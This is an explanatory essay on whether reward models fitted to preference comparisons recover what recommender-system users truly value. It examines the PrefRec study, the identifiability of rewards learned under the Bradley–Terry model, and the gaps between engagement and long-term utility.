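# Whether a reward model learned from preferences recovers what users of recommender systems truly value

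## What is a learned reward model in a recommender system, and what would it have to recover?

A recommender system is software that selects items for the users of an online service, such as the next video on YouTube, the first products in an Amazon search, or the posts in an Instagram feed. Most large services rank items by how likely each user is to click, watch, like or share them. Some engineers now train recommenders by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of past choices to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can over time. Engineers can write a formula for that reward by hand or fit a reward model to data. A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that assigns a number to a recommendation made to a user in a given state.

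The data can be comparisons in which a person or a program judged one item, or one stretch of a user's activity, better than another. The fitted function then stands in for a "true reward" that nobody has written down. Whether the two match depends on what the true reward is meant to be and how close a match the task requires.

### From predicted reactions to a ranked feed

Modern recommenders work in two stages, first retrieving a manageable set of candidates and then ranking them. *Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this design to the size of the largest catalogues, which hold hundreds of millions of items, too many for a single ranking model to score each time someone opens an app.

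X, formerly Twitter, has published an unusual amount about how it does the ordering. In the code that X (2026) described in May, a neural network predicts how likely a particular user is to react to each candidate post in each of fifteen ways, among them liking it, replying, lingering over it, blocking its author and reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

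score = Σ weightᵢ × P(reactionᵢ)

Twitter released an earlier formula for scoring posts in 2023, the first from any major social media platform according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. On 13 August 2026 the company published the weights now in use. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) reports that copying a post's link weighs forty times as much as a like. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post about the same code, puts a like at 0.5, a reply at 5 and a report at minus 234. These weights multiply the predicted probability that the user will take each action, not counts of what other people did. A 10% chance that the user will like a post adds 0.05 to its score, as does a 1% chance of a reply. A chance of about one in 4,700 that the user will report the post cancels either of them.

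A ranking algorithm typically has a weighted sum like this at its core, often with hundreds more terms, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), a write-up of a workshop with staff from seven platforms. The outcomes these sums predict are usually called engagement, which means measurable use of a service, such as clicks, watch time, session length and return visits.

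The predictions come from data, but somebody has to choose the weights, which at X are constants in a configuration file. Platforms often want the weights that keep the most users over the long run, and Cunningham and colleagues found no consensus on how to estimate them. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so a company can try only a few of the possible combinations. Logs of past behaviour mix the effect of an action with unobserved differences between people who took it and people who didn't.

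### Why platforms turned to reinforcement learning

A change to a recommender system can have opposite effects on engagement in the short and long term. Cunningham and colleagues collected two examples from YouTube's own accounts. In 2012 YouTube stopped maximising clicks alone and began to maximise a mixture of clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but in the long run more users stayed. When YouTube later pushed down videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but by three months it had risen above that of users whose feeds had not changed. A system that optimised only for users' next reaction would have rejected both changes.

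Reinforcement learning suits such problems because it maximises a sum of future rewards. A session on a short-video app illustrates its main terms. Suppose Ana opens the app on the tram. Her **state** is what the system has on record about her at that moment: her age, how often she likes videos, and what she has just watched. The **policy** is the rule the recommender uses to choose what to show in each state. The recommender shows her a cooking clip, and she watches to the end, which changes her state. It then shows a football clip, which she skips, and a six-minute video of exercises for a sore knee, after which she closes the app. The sequence of states and recommendations is a **trajectory**, and any part of it is a segment.

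Now suppose that a reward function gives these three recommendations 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8. The **return** is their sum, 2.0. Engineers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, Ana's session has a return of about 1.82. If the aim is to bring her back next week, the trajectory must also include her later visits, and a good policy has a high expected return over that longer period.

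This can work when someone can specify a reward. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) trained a recommender on the discounted return of whole sessions. The reward included the share of each recommendation that the user listened to. This recommender had a higher estimated return than recommenders trained to predict the user's actions, but scored modestly worse on standard retrieval measures.

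The numbers 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 were made up. Ana may have closed the app because of the knee video or because the tram had reached her stop. If she returns two days later, nobody can tell which of the three recommendations led her to return. *PrefRec* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2022) argues that a reward for long-term use should agree with the final goal and be dense enough to guide the policy at every step. Hand-written rewards tend to fail one of these requirements. A reward given only when a session ends, or when a user's habits change, agrees with the goal but is too sparse to learn from. A reward for each click is dense, but it can pull the policy away from the goal.

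Pinterest's engineers ran into both difficulties. In *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) looked for behaviour that precedes a lasting rise in use. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of two weeks, about 4% of whom were then active on at least three days in each of the next two. Clicks were positively associated with this rise when the engineers ranked each day's clicks against the user's own history. The association turned negative when they measured clicks per item shown, because many of those clicks reflected broad, shallow browsing. An engineer who relied on the first measure would therefore have rewarded the wrong behaviour. Saving items was positively associated with the rise under both methods.

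Hand-written rewards also often include diversity. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* (2026) found that a method with a fixed diversity bonus only slightly increased the length of simulated interactions and their total reward.

### Fitting a reward to comparisons

Xue and colleagues propose training a reward model on comparisons between long user records instead of specifying a reward for each step. It is hard to say what one video contributed to Ana's habits over a month, but much easier to compare the record of a user who comes more and more often with that of a user who drifts away and pick the better one.

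Turning verdicts into numbers takes an assumption about how the two relate. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds of preferring one option grow exponentially with the difference between the two options' scores. For trajectories A and B, the score is the sum R of the rewards that the model gives to each step, usually without a discount:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

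Suppose Ana's session on the tram, A, has a return of 2 and another session, B, has a return of 1. The difference is 1, so the probability that a labeller prefers A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%. Returns of 102 and 101 would give the same probability, because it depends only on the difference.

Training reverses this calculation by starting with the labellers' choices and looking for rewards that make them likely. For each comparison, engineers compute the cross-entropy loss, −ln P(the option the labeller preferred), and they adjust the network to minimise the total. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.731, or 0.31, if the labeller chose A, and −ln 0.269, or 1.31, if the labeller chose B. A network that scored the two sessions equally would have a loss of 0.69 either way. If labellers choose A in 73 out of 100 such cases, the average loss is lowest when the returns differ by about 1, so the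 rate of disagreement determines the size of the gap. If they always choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap widens, and only the limits of the training stop the gap from growing.

Nobody scores the knee video directly. But if trajectories that show such videos to users in states like Ana's are preferred more often than otherwise similar ones, the network can lower its loss by giving those recommendations higher rewards. With enough varied comparisons, it learns to divide the credit for a trajectory among individual steps. The engineers can then use the fitted model to assign a reward to each logged recommendation and train a policy on the resulting data.

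All of this assumes that people judge a segment by the sum of its rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) dispute this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They propose that people judge how far the choices in a segment fall short of the best ones available. If they are right, the same preferences can imply a different reward function.

### Four things that "true reward" can mean

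The knee video shows how much depends on the target.

Comparisons give the most direct evidence about the **labeller's criterion**, the rule or judgement by which a person or program decided which option was better. Suppose a program labelled the options by the rule that longer sessions are better. The video would count as a poor recommendation for Ana, because she ended her session when she put her phone down to do the exercises. Xue and colleagues used a scripted labeller of this kind, which judged by session length or visiting frequency. Even if a reward model matched such a rule perfectly, engineers could use it to learn about other things only as far as the rule tracks them.

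**Long-term engagement** is measurable use over weeks or months. For Pinterest, Wang and colleagues define the ideal reward as 1 if the user comes back and is active within a set time after a recommendation, and 0 if not. Ana returns three times a week for two months to repeat the exercises, so the video does well on this target.

**Reported satisfaction** is what users say when asked. After a video, Ana answers a survey question about whether it was worth her time. She found the video dull and gives it three stars out of five, but she might give the app as a whole five stars. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate questions about an item from questions about the service. Few users answer either kind, so reinforcement learning methods usually treat satisfaction as a sparse reward, as *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026)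 notes in its review of earlier work.

A year later, Ana climbs stairs without pain and considers the video the most useful thing the app ever showed her. This is an example of **long-term utility**, which is how much a service benefits a user over months or years, in the user's own considered judgement. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) similarly defines a single item's true value as how the user would value it on reflection, rather than their immediate, automatic preference.

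*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show how engagement can differ from utility. In the model, engagement rises by one whenever the user picks a recommended item over doing something else, while utility rises by the item's value to the user, so a tolerable video and a wonderful one add the same engagement. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that tries out niche items first produces 0.12% less engagement but 53.4% more utility than the policy that maximises engagement. These figures follow from the model's assumptions about tastes and were not measured on a real platform, though Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a related gap on X, whose feed amplified posts that conflicted with users' stated values.

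A proxy reward is a measurable quantity that engineers optimise in place of the true reward, so whether something is a proxy depends on the target. Return visits are a proxy if the goal is to make users better off, but they are the true reward if the goal is to keep users. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) treats engagement signals as proxies, which designers choose as indicators of value but which will not fully match it.

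Published claims can blur these distinctions. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* reports better "long-term utility" based on estimated returns within sessions. *LLM-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Interactive Recommendation* treats longer interactions and more cumulative reward as signs of long-term satisfaction. These measures may be reasonable proxies, but neither result involves a user's considered judgement.

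### How close a match has to be

Even once the target is settled, "recovery" can have a stronger or weaker meaning. The table gives the returns of three hypothetical policies under the true reward and under four learned ones. One policy shows videos from accounts the user follows, one shows a mixed feed, and one shows whatever is trending.

| Reward | Followed accounts | Mixed feed | Trending |
|---|---|---|---|
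| True reward | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Learned: same numbers | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Learned: every number doubled | 20 | 12 | 2 |
| Learned: same ranking of the three | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Learned: same best policy only | 10 | 1 | 6 |

Recovering the **same numbers** means assigning every recommendation in every state its exact true reward. Bradley–Terry comparisons are unlikely to make this possible, because the formula depends only on differences between returns.

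Recovering the **same numbers up to harmless changes** is less demanding. Doubling every reward is harmless because it doesn't change any choice between policies. Potential shaping, which adds bonuses and deductions that cancel out along a trajectory, is also harmless. But doubling is harmful if a company adds the learned reward to something else, such as advertising revenue, because it changes how much each counts.

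A team choosing which of several candidate recommenders to launch needs a learned reward that gives the **same ranking of policies** as the true reward. How hard this is depends on which policies are being compared. The fourth reward in the table orders the three policies correctly, but it fails when the list also includes a policy that randomly gives each user either the followed accounts or the trending feed, with equal probability. This policy has a true return of 5.5, which puts it below the mixed feed, but the learned reward puts it far above. To rank every possible policy correctly, including random mixtures, a reward model has to get the relative spacing of the policies' returns right as well as their order.

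A learned reward with the **same best policy** as the true reward is enough if the recommender will find that policy and the company will run it. If the followed-accounts feed proves too expensive to run, the last reward in the table ranks trending videos highest among the remaining options. They earn a true reward of 1, while the mixed feed would have earned 6. The difference of 5 is the regret, the true reward lost by using the learned reward to choose a policy instead of running the best one available.

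*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives the general condition for when data are sufficient to learn a reward function for a particular use. Many reward functions may fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. The data are still sufficient if all of these functions give the same result for whatever someone wants to compute from the reward, such as the best policy. Comparisons might therefore be enough to train a recommender but not to measure how much better off its users are.

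Anyone who claims that a reward model has recovered the true reward must therefore specify which of the four targets and which of the four strengths they mean. The easiest figure to report is how often the model predicts the labeller's verdicts, which concerns the labeller's criterion. Even for that target, a high score does not guarantee that the policy the model rates best is the right one, because that policy may lead users through trajectories unlike any the labeller compared.

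## What did a test on a short-video platform find?

Xue and colleagues tested PrefRec, their method for learning from comparisons between user records, on data from a real service. They asked, among other things, whether the learned rewards reflect "the true underlying rewards". They were unusually well placed to answer this because they had written the labeller's rule themselves and so knew exactly what the reward model was supposed to match.

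### Engagement levels and a scripted teacher

The researchers followed about 100,000 users of a leading short-video platform for months and recorded more than 25 million recommendations. *ResAct* (Xue, Cai and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper with the same first author, describes what appears to be the same dataset, with about 6.1 million sessions averaging only four recommendations each.

For each recommendation, the log has 245 numbers for the user's state, such as age, gender and past rate of likes, and eight numbers for the video. It has no rewards. The researchers therefore gave each session a level from 0 to 5 for its depth, which is the number of recommendations in it, and another level for how soon the user came back. Both levels compare users with their own averages:

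depth level = session depth / user's average depth

frequency level = user's average time between visits / time between these two visits

They round each ratio down to a whole number and cap it at 5. Suppose Ana usually watches four videos a session and returns after 24 hours. A session of three videos has depth level 0, a session of ten has level 2, and a session of 20 or more has level 5. Returning after 10 hours gives a frequency level of 2, and returning after 30 hours gives 0. The levels use personal averages because, according to *ResAct*, a reward proportional to raw session length would steer the recommender towards people who already use the app heavily.

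Xue and colleagues drew 20,000 pairs of users who had each received more than 200 recommendations. They took a random segment of 100 recommendations from each user's history. A scripted teacher, a program that labels comparisons by a fixed rule, then added up the levels in each segment and marked the one with the higher total as preferred. No person judged any of the pairs, although the researchers describe the result as a dataset of human feedback.

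Scripted teachers are common in this field because they supply a known right answer. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, a 2017 paper on learning from choices between short clips of behaviour, used one alongside human labellers. Some later teachers imitate human weaknesses. *RIME* (2024) describes one that reverses a random fraction of its labels, one that gives more weight to the end of a segment, and one that labels close pairs as equal. The PrefRec teacher had none of these weaknesses, and it gave the same label whether one segment beat the other by one level or by twenty.

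The teacher's rule also differs from the idea that motivated the method, which was to prefer users whose activity grows to users who drift away. Because the rule uses a sum, it ignores the order of sessions. Four sessions at levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the same total as four at levels 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the scripted teacher would score growth and decline as a tie. It can favour growth only indirectly, when a segment happens to come from a period when the user was more active than usual.

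The depth task may have a worse problem. The researchers measure the level at the end of each session, which suggests that the teacher counts it once per session, though they don't say so. Every segment has 100 recommendations, so a segment with longer sessions has fewer sessions. One segment from Ana's history might have 25 sessions of four videos, each session at level 1, for a total of 25. Another might have ten sessions of ten videos, each at level 2, for a total of 20. The teacher would prefer the segment with shorter sessions, even though the task is meant to lengthen them. Without the rounding and the cap, nearly every segment from the same user would have the same total, 100 divided by that user's average depth. If the teacher instead counts a session's level once for every recommendation in it, the problem disappears, because the totals become 100 and 200.

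### How PrefRec trains a policy

The researchers first trained the reward model, a small neural network, on its own for three passes over the comparisons. They found that policies did worse without this pre-training. They then took logged steps from 80% of the users. Each step contained a state, a recommended video and the next state but no reward, so they used the reward model to fill it in.

A policy also has to account for what happens after the next video. Reinforcement learning methods often do this with a Q-function, where Q(s, a) is the expected return from showing video a in state s and following the policy from then on. Training usually makes Q(s, a) match the reward for this step plus the discounted Q-value of the video the policy would show next. This worked badly in PrefRec. Xue and colleagues suspect that the policy chose videos very different from the logged ones, for which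 the learned functions were unreliable.

They therefore added a separate value function, V(s), which estimates how good a state is from logged recommendations only. They trained Q(s, a) to match

r̂(s, a) + γV(s′)

where r̂ is the learned reward, s′ is the next state and γ is 0.9. If V were simply the average Q-value of the logged recommendations, it would describe the old recommender, which the researchers wanted to beat. They used expectile regression instead, which penalises V more heavily for being too low than for being too high. At their setting of 0.7, the weights on the two kinds of squared error are 0.7 and 0.3. Suppose the log contains two recommendations in the same state, with Q-values of 0 and 10. The average is 5, but V settles at 7, where the two pulls balance: 0.7 × (10 − 7) = 0.3 × (7 − 0).

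The policy then learns to choose videos with high Q-values. This step still evaluates Q at the policy's own choices, some of which may be unlike anything in the log, so the value function reduces the original problem but doesn't remove it.

The reward model continued to train on the same 20,000 comparisons while the policy trained. Xue and colleagues argue that this fine-tuning helps the model keep up with shifts in human preferences. In this test, preferences could not shift because a fixed rule had produced all the labels. Freezing the reward model nevertheless made the policy worse, perhaps because three passes had not been enough to train it.

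The discount factor makes the method focus less on the long term than its purpose suggests. With γ at 0.9, a reward that comes 25 recommendations later, or about six average sessions, counts for only 7% of an immediate one, but the comparisons give all 100 steps equal weight. For the policy to seek visits far in the future, the reward model would have to give a high reward immediately to the videos that lead to them.

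### What the accuracy curve can show

Xue and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the learned rewards are sound. The first is that the reward model got better at predicting the teacher's preferences over training, with accuracy rising and loss falling well below its starting value. But both were measured on the preferences used in training, and a network with 245 inputs for the user alone could improve on those partly by memorising them.

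*MARS Technical Report* (2026) describes another team's learned reward model, which predicts clicks and purchases from lists of recommendations. On data from after its training period, the model had an AUC of 0.76 for clicks and 0.81 for purchases. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5.

Even perfect accuracy on new pairs would not show that the rewards for individual steps are right. Suppose Ana's segment has a total of 30 and Ben's has 20. A reward model could rank the two segments correctly by giving 0.3 to every recommendation made to someone with Ana's profile and 0.2 to every recommendation made to someone with Ben's, regardless of the video. Each PrefRec pair came from two users, and the state included their age, gender and habits, so a model could have learned this shortcut. Such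 a model would predict the teacher's preferences well but contain no direct information about which video to show.

The target was also narrower than "true underlying rewards" suggests. It was the labeller's criterion, which was an engagement formula. In *ResAct*, engineers had already used almost the same levels as a hand-written reward. PrefRec therefore tried to recover a known formula from comparisons, which is a reasonable test of the technique but not of whether it finds what users value. Xue and colleagues treat rising activity as a sign that a user is satisfied, but a delighted user and a compulsive one can have identical levels, and nothing in the data could confirm or refute the assumption. *ResAct*, however, warns in its ethics statement that a method for increasing the time and frequency of use "will inevitably cause addiction issues".

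### What the policy scores can show

Xue and colleagues also tested the trained policies on the remaining 20% of users. They used normalised capped importance sampling, which estimates a new policy's results from logged sessions by giving more weight to those the policy would have been likely to produce. The score is the weighted average of the sessions' levels.

| Method | Depth | Frequency | Mixture |
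|---|---|---|---|
| PrefRec | 0.4229 | 1.7706 | 1.3788 |
| Best baseline | 0.3495 (TD3) | 1.1408 (DDPG) | 1.0642 (DDPG) |
| Imitation of logged recommendations | 0.3202 | 0.6406 | 0.5348 |

TD3 and DDPG are general-purpose reinforcement learning algorithms. PrefRec beat the best baseline by 21% on depth, 55% on frequency and 30% on a mixture of the two, and these differences are far larger than the reported confidence intervals. One small flaw is that the researchers tracked progress during training on 500 users from the test set, then kept the best models, apparently judged by their scores on those users, before testing them on the whole set.

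The score uses the same levels as the teacher, so it is a fair test of whether a policy meets the teacher's criterion, but it can't reveal a fault in the criterion itself. If the levels reward compulsive use, a policy that encourages compulsive use will score well.

PrefRec's lead over the baselines also does not show that its reward model was good, because the baselines probably used the same one. Xue and colleagues never state this, but several details suggest it. The stored steps had no other reward. The caption to their learning curves describes the algorithms as running "under the framework of PrefRec". They also write that the generic algorithms performed poorly "without explicit rewards", and they treat DDPG as a version of PrefRec without the value function. If all the reinforcement learning methods shared a learned reward, the gaps of 21%, 55% and 30% measure the benefit of PrefRec's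 optimiser. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey that cites PrefRec as its example from recommendation, warns more generally that a policy's performance depends on the optimisation algorithm as well as on the reward.

The lead over imitation is more relevant because imitation uses no reward. DDPG scored 78% higher than imitation on frequency, and PrefRec scored almost three times as high as imitation. The learned reward seems to have provided some guidance towards sessions with quick returns. On depth, most of the baselines barely differed from imitation, and two did slightly worse.

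*ResAct* trained the same algorithms on explicit levels, which allows another rough comparison. The two papers define the levels slightly differently, but imitation scores almost the same in both, which suggests that the scales are close.

| Algorithm | Depth: learned reward | Depth: explicit levels | Frequency: learned reward | Frequency: explicit levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.3211 | 0.3290 | 1.1408 | 0.6375 |
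| TD3 | 0.3495 | 0.4015 | 0.9714 | 0.6756 |
| TD3_BC | 0.3246 | 0.3671 | 0.6781 | 0.6436 |
| BCQ | 0.3142 | 0.3836 | 0.6580 | 0.6837 |
| IQL | 0.3311 | 0.3430 | 1.0354 | 0.6296 |
| Imitation | 0.3202 | 0.3186 | 0.6406 | 0.6404 |

On depth, all five reinforcement learning algorithms did better with the explicit levels, possibly because the teacher's verdicts compared segments of fixed length and so may have contained little information about depth. On frequency, four of the five did better with the learned reward, and DDPG did 79% better. One possible reason is that the explicit reward arrives only at the end of a session, while the learned one is dense. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* similarly found that training on human feedback worked better than training on the real reward for some tasks, and suggested that the reward learned from feedback might be better shaped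 for learning.

If the frequency comparison holds, it undermines using policy scores to measure recovery. An exact copy of the explicit levels would match the target perfectly, but most of these algorithms would score lower with it than they did with the learned reward.

Policies can also do well when trained on the wrong rewards. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop forward using only logged data. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers, or the negatives of the true rewards. The resulting policies often hopped better than the policies that had produced the data, and occasionally better than policies trained on the true rewards. Algorithms for logged data tend to avoid actions whose outcomes aren't in the log. The recordings in this task stopped when the robot fell, so a policy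 that stayed close to the data kept the robot upright.

Li and colleagues found the same effect with IQL, the algorithm from which PrefRec takes its expectile regression. How far this applies to short videos is unclear, because their recordings don't end early because of a fall. DDPG has no built-in caution about unfamiliar actions and also beat imitation on frequency, so caution alone is unlikely to explain the PrefRec results. But without a run that used wrong rewards, nobody can tell how much of any score came from the learned reward.

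### Checks the data would have allowed

The researchers had the logs, the levels and a teacher that could label new pairs at no cost. With these they could have run several more direct tests:

- They could have measured accuracy on pairs of test users whom the reward model had never encountered. They restricted the policy's training data to 80% of the users but don't mention doing so for the comparisons, so the reward model may have trained on some of the test users' histories.
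- They could have trained a second reward model on the users' states alone, without the videos. If it predicted new verdicts equally well, the full model's accuracy would be no evidence that it had learned anything about recommendations.
- They could have added up the predicted rewards within each session and calculated the correlation with that session's level. Doing this separately for each user would stop differences between users from inflating the result.
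- They could have trained PrefRec's own optimiser on the explicit levels, as *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* did with the real reward. The difference in scores would then be due to the reward, because everything else would be the same.
- They could have repeated the training with constant, random and negated rewards.
- They could have tested whether high predicted rewards in one month went with more active days in the next. This would have brought the test closer to long-term engagement, which neither the teacher nor the score measured directly.

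The runs with wrong rewards matter because some datasets can't be used to tell a good reward from a bad one. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) found that on many standard datasets, policies trained with every reward set to zero or another constant did as well as or better than policies trained with the true reward. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) therefore compares true and wrong rewards on each dataset before using that dataset to judge a method.

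*What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) has since used such controls to study policies that put a narrow range of products at the top of users' lists after training on a learned reward. With random rewards and otherwise matching settings, the number of different products in first place stayed within 21 of its starting value. A rule-based reward didn't cause the narrowing either, which points to the learned reward as the cause.

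Most of these checks test whether PrefRec recovered its teacher's rule. To learn whether the rule resembled human judgement, the researchers would have needed people to label some of the same pairs. Studies of simulated robots suggest that people's labels could differ from the rule's. In a maze task in *Preference Transformer* (2023), a human labeller noticed which way the robot was heading and chose correctly, while the scripted teacher, which only added up rewards, did not. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) found that one method performed much worse with a scripted teacher than with human labellers, and cautions against treating the two as interchangeable. People who compared user records might notice the growth and decline that a sum of levels misses. But they would still be judging someone else's activity, and Ana's record would show them a six-minute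 video followed by the end of a session, not whether her knee got better.

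## Can comparisons pin down the reward, even with unlimited data?

With unlimited comparisons, engineers would know exactly how often labellers prefer any segment to any other, but several reward functions might still produce the same frequencies. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would single it out, at least up to harmless changes. Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to a reward leave various kinds of data the same. Their theorems describe a best case, in which labellers judge segments by the sum of the rewards.

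### Changes that leave the comparisons as they were

**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.

**Potential shaping** gives every state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ by

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose that Φ is 2 when Ana has just watched a cooking clip and 0 otherwise, and that γ is 0.9. Entering the cooking state adds a bonus of 1.8. Leaving it one step later subtracts 2, which is discounted to 1.8. The two cancel, so a recommender gains nothing by steering her through cooking clips, and the best policies stay the same.

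Rewards can also change freely on steps that never occur. Some of these steps are impossible, such as one that takes Ana from "has watched a thousand videos" to "has never used the app". Others are possible, but only from states that no user ever reaches.

Which of these changes remain open depends on what labellers compare and on whether they make mistakes.

| What labellers compare | Their verdicts | What unlimited data leave open |
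|---|---|---|
| Segments of any length from any state | Noisy, as in the Bradley–Terry model | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Whole trajectories from a starting state | Noisy, as in the Bradley–Terry model | Rewards of unreachable steps, and potential shaping with the same Φ in every starting state |
| Segments of any length from any state | Free of mistakes | Rewards of impossible steps, positive scaling and, in some environments, any change that keeps individual rewards in the same order and zero at zero |
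| Whole trajectories from a starting state | Free of mistakes | At least unreachable steps, positive scaling and the same potential shaping |

The apparently complete success in the top row requires very flexible comparisons. Labellers must sometimes compare a single step with an empty segment, in which nothing happens. Judging whether one video is better than no video fixes the reward's zero point. PrefRec's segments all contained 100 recommendations, so its data included no such comparisons.

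### Why mistakes help

The table also shows that noisy verdicts can determine more than perfect ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the share p of labellers who prefer A to B gives the difference between the returns:

R_A − R_B = ln(p / (1 − p))

Labellers who never made mistakes would choose A however small the difference, so the engineers would learn only that A was better.

When a recommendation's outcome is uncertain, the best choice can depend on how much the user values each outcome, which a ranking doesn't show. Suppose a recommender can show Ana a safe clip worth 0 or an unusual one that is equally likely to delight or annoy her, and annoyance is worth −10. If delight is worth 11, the unusual clip averages 0.5 and the recommender should show it. If delight is worth 9, it averages −0.5 and the safe clip is better. In both cases, a perfect labeller ranks delight above the safe clip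 and the safe clip above annoyance. Knox and colleagues use these numbers to prove that perfect comparisons of summed rewards can fail to determine the best policy.

The teacher in PrefRec never made mistakes either. Its judgments may still have given some information about how much better one session was than another, because each segment combined many sessions. For example, if three middling sessions beat one excellent session but three dull ones don't, that limits how much better the excellent session can be. How much such judgments narrow down the reward depends on which combinations of sessions occur.

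The information in noisy verdicts is fragile because it depends on the exact form of the noise. If a labeller picked the wrong option 10% of the time, however large the gap in value, the better option would win 90% of comparisons in every pair, and the formula would always give a difference of 2.2. Extracting the information can also take a great deal of data. In the gamble example, a Bradley–Terry labeller would prefer the safe clip to delight about once in 8,100 comparisons if delight were worth 9, and about once in 60,000 if it were worth 11. Engineers who had verdicts on only that pair would need tens of thousands of them to choose the right clip.

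### A reward learned in one app may fail in another

Suppose half of the users who see the knee video finish it and half skip it. The true reward is 2 for finishing and 0 for skipping, which averages 1. A reward function that gives 0 for finishing and 2 for skipping has the same average. Engineers might try to infer a reward from the choices of an ideal decision-maker, but those choices, like some other kinds of data, depend only on such averages, so they fit both functions equally well.

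The difference appears when the app changes. If a redesign raises the share of people who finish to 90%, the true average rises to 1.8, while the other function's average falls to 0.2. Skalse and colleagues prove that with this kind of data, a learned reward can imply anything about recommendations whose consequences have changed.

Comparisons between segments avoid this problem, because the labeller can see whether Ana finished the video. But they still don't determine the rewards of steps that were impossible in the old app. If the redesign lets users queue a whole course of exercises, no earlier comparison involved such a queue, and its reward will be whatever the network extrapolates. PrefRec's reward model is also limited because it takes in the user's state and the video but not what happens next, so it would give the knee video about the same reward before and after the redesign.

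### The added constant

Perfect labelling is one of three situations in which Knox and colleagues found that comparisons of summed rewards may not determine the best policy. Another occurs when labellers compare single videos and the discount factor is unknown. Suppose a gossip clip is worth 1 and leads nowhere, while a cooking lesson is worth 0.4 and leads to a second lesson worth 0.8. The two lessons together return 1.12 if the discount factor is 0.9, which is more than the clip, but only 0.8 if it is 0.5. Labellers comparing single videos would give the same answers in both cases.

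The remaining problem may be the most serious for recommender systems. Suppose a good video is worth 1 and a filler video, which Ana watches only because it is there, is worth −0.5. If we add 1 to every reward, the good video is worth 2 and the filler video is worth 0.5.

| Reward | Good video | Filler | Five good videos, then stop | Five good videos, then ten fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | −0.5 | 5 | 0 |
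| True plus 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 10 | 15 |

No comparison between segments of equal length can reveal the change. Under the true reward, three good videos score 3 and one good video with two fillers scores 0. Under the altered reward, they score 6 and 3. The difference is still 3, so 95% of labellers prefer the three good videos in both cases. But the altered reward changes the recommender's best policy from letting Ana go after five videos to keeping her scrolling through filler.

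A negative constant does the opposite. Subtracting 2 makes even a good video worth −1, so the best policy is to end the session at once. Knox and colleagues ran into this problem in experiments where a simulated agent had to reach a goal on a grid. Without a workaround, reward models based on summed rewards performed extremely badly with both human and artificial labels.

The constant does not change how policies rank if sessions never end or if they all have the same number of steps. With γ at 0.9, for example, adding 1 to the reward at every step of an endless session raises every policy's return by 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods that infer travellers' preferences from their routes and activities, gives similar conditions.

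Engineers can therefore avoid the problem by treating Ana's history as one endless sequence in which closing the app leads to the next visit. But if she can delete the app for good, the sequence can end, and the constant affects how much the policy gains by delaying that end. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) proves that, for the trajectories that the data cover, Bradley–Terry comparisons determine returns only up to a constant. In PrefRec, every segment had the same length, so comparisons could not have revealed a constant added to each step's reward.

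### Do people judge by regret?

In the alternative model that Knox and colleagues propose, people judge a segment by its regret, or how far its choices fell short of the best available. When chance plays no part, the regret of a segment is

regret = V\*(start) − (sum of rewards + V\*(end))

where V\*(s) is the return that the best policy would earn from state s onwards. Suppose that two segments begin in a state where V\* is 10. In one, Ana watches three amusing clips worth 1 each and ends up bored, with a V\* of 2. Its regret is 10 − (3 + 2) = 5. In the other, she watches introductions to several courses, worth 1 in total, and finds one she wants to follow, which leaves her with a V\* of 8. Its regret is 10 − (1 + 8) = 1. A labeller who adds up rewards prefers the clips, while one who judges by regret prefers the courses. When outcomes depend on chance, the researchers instead add up V\*(s)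 − Q\*(s, a) for each step, where Q\* is the expected return from a choice if the best policy takes over afterwards. A good recommendation then has no regret even if it turns out badly.

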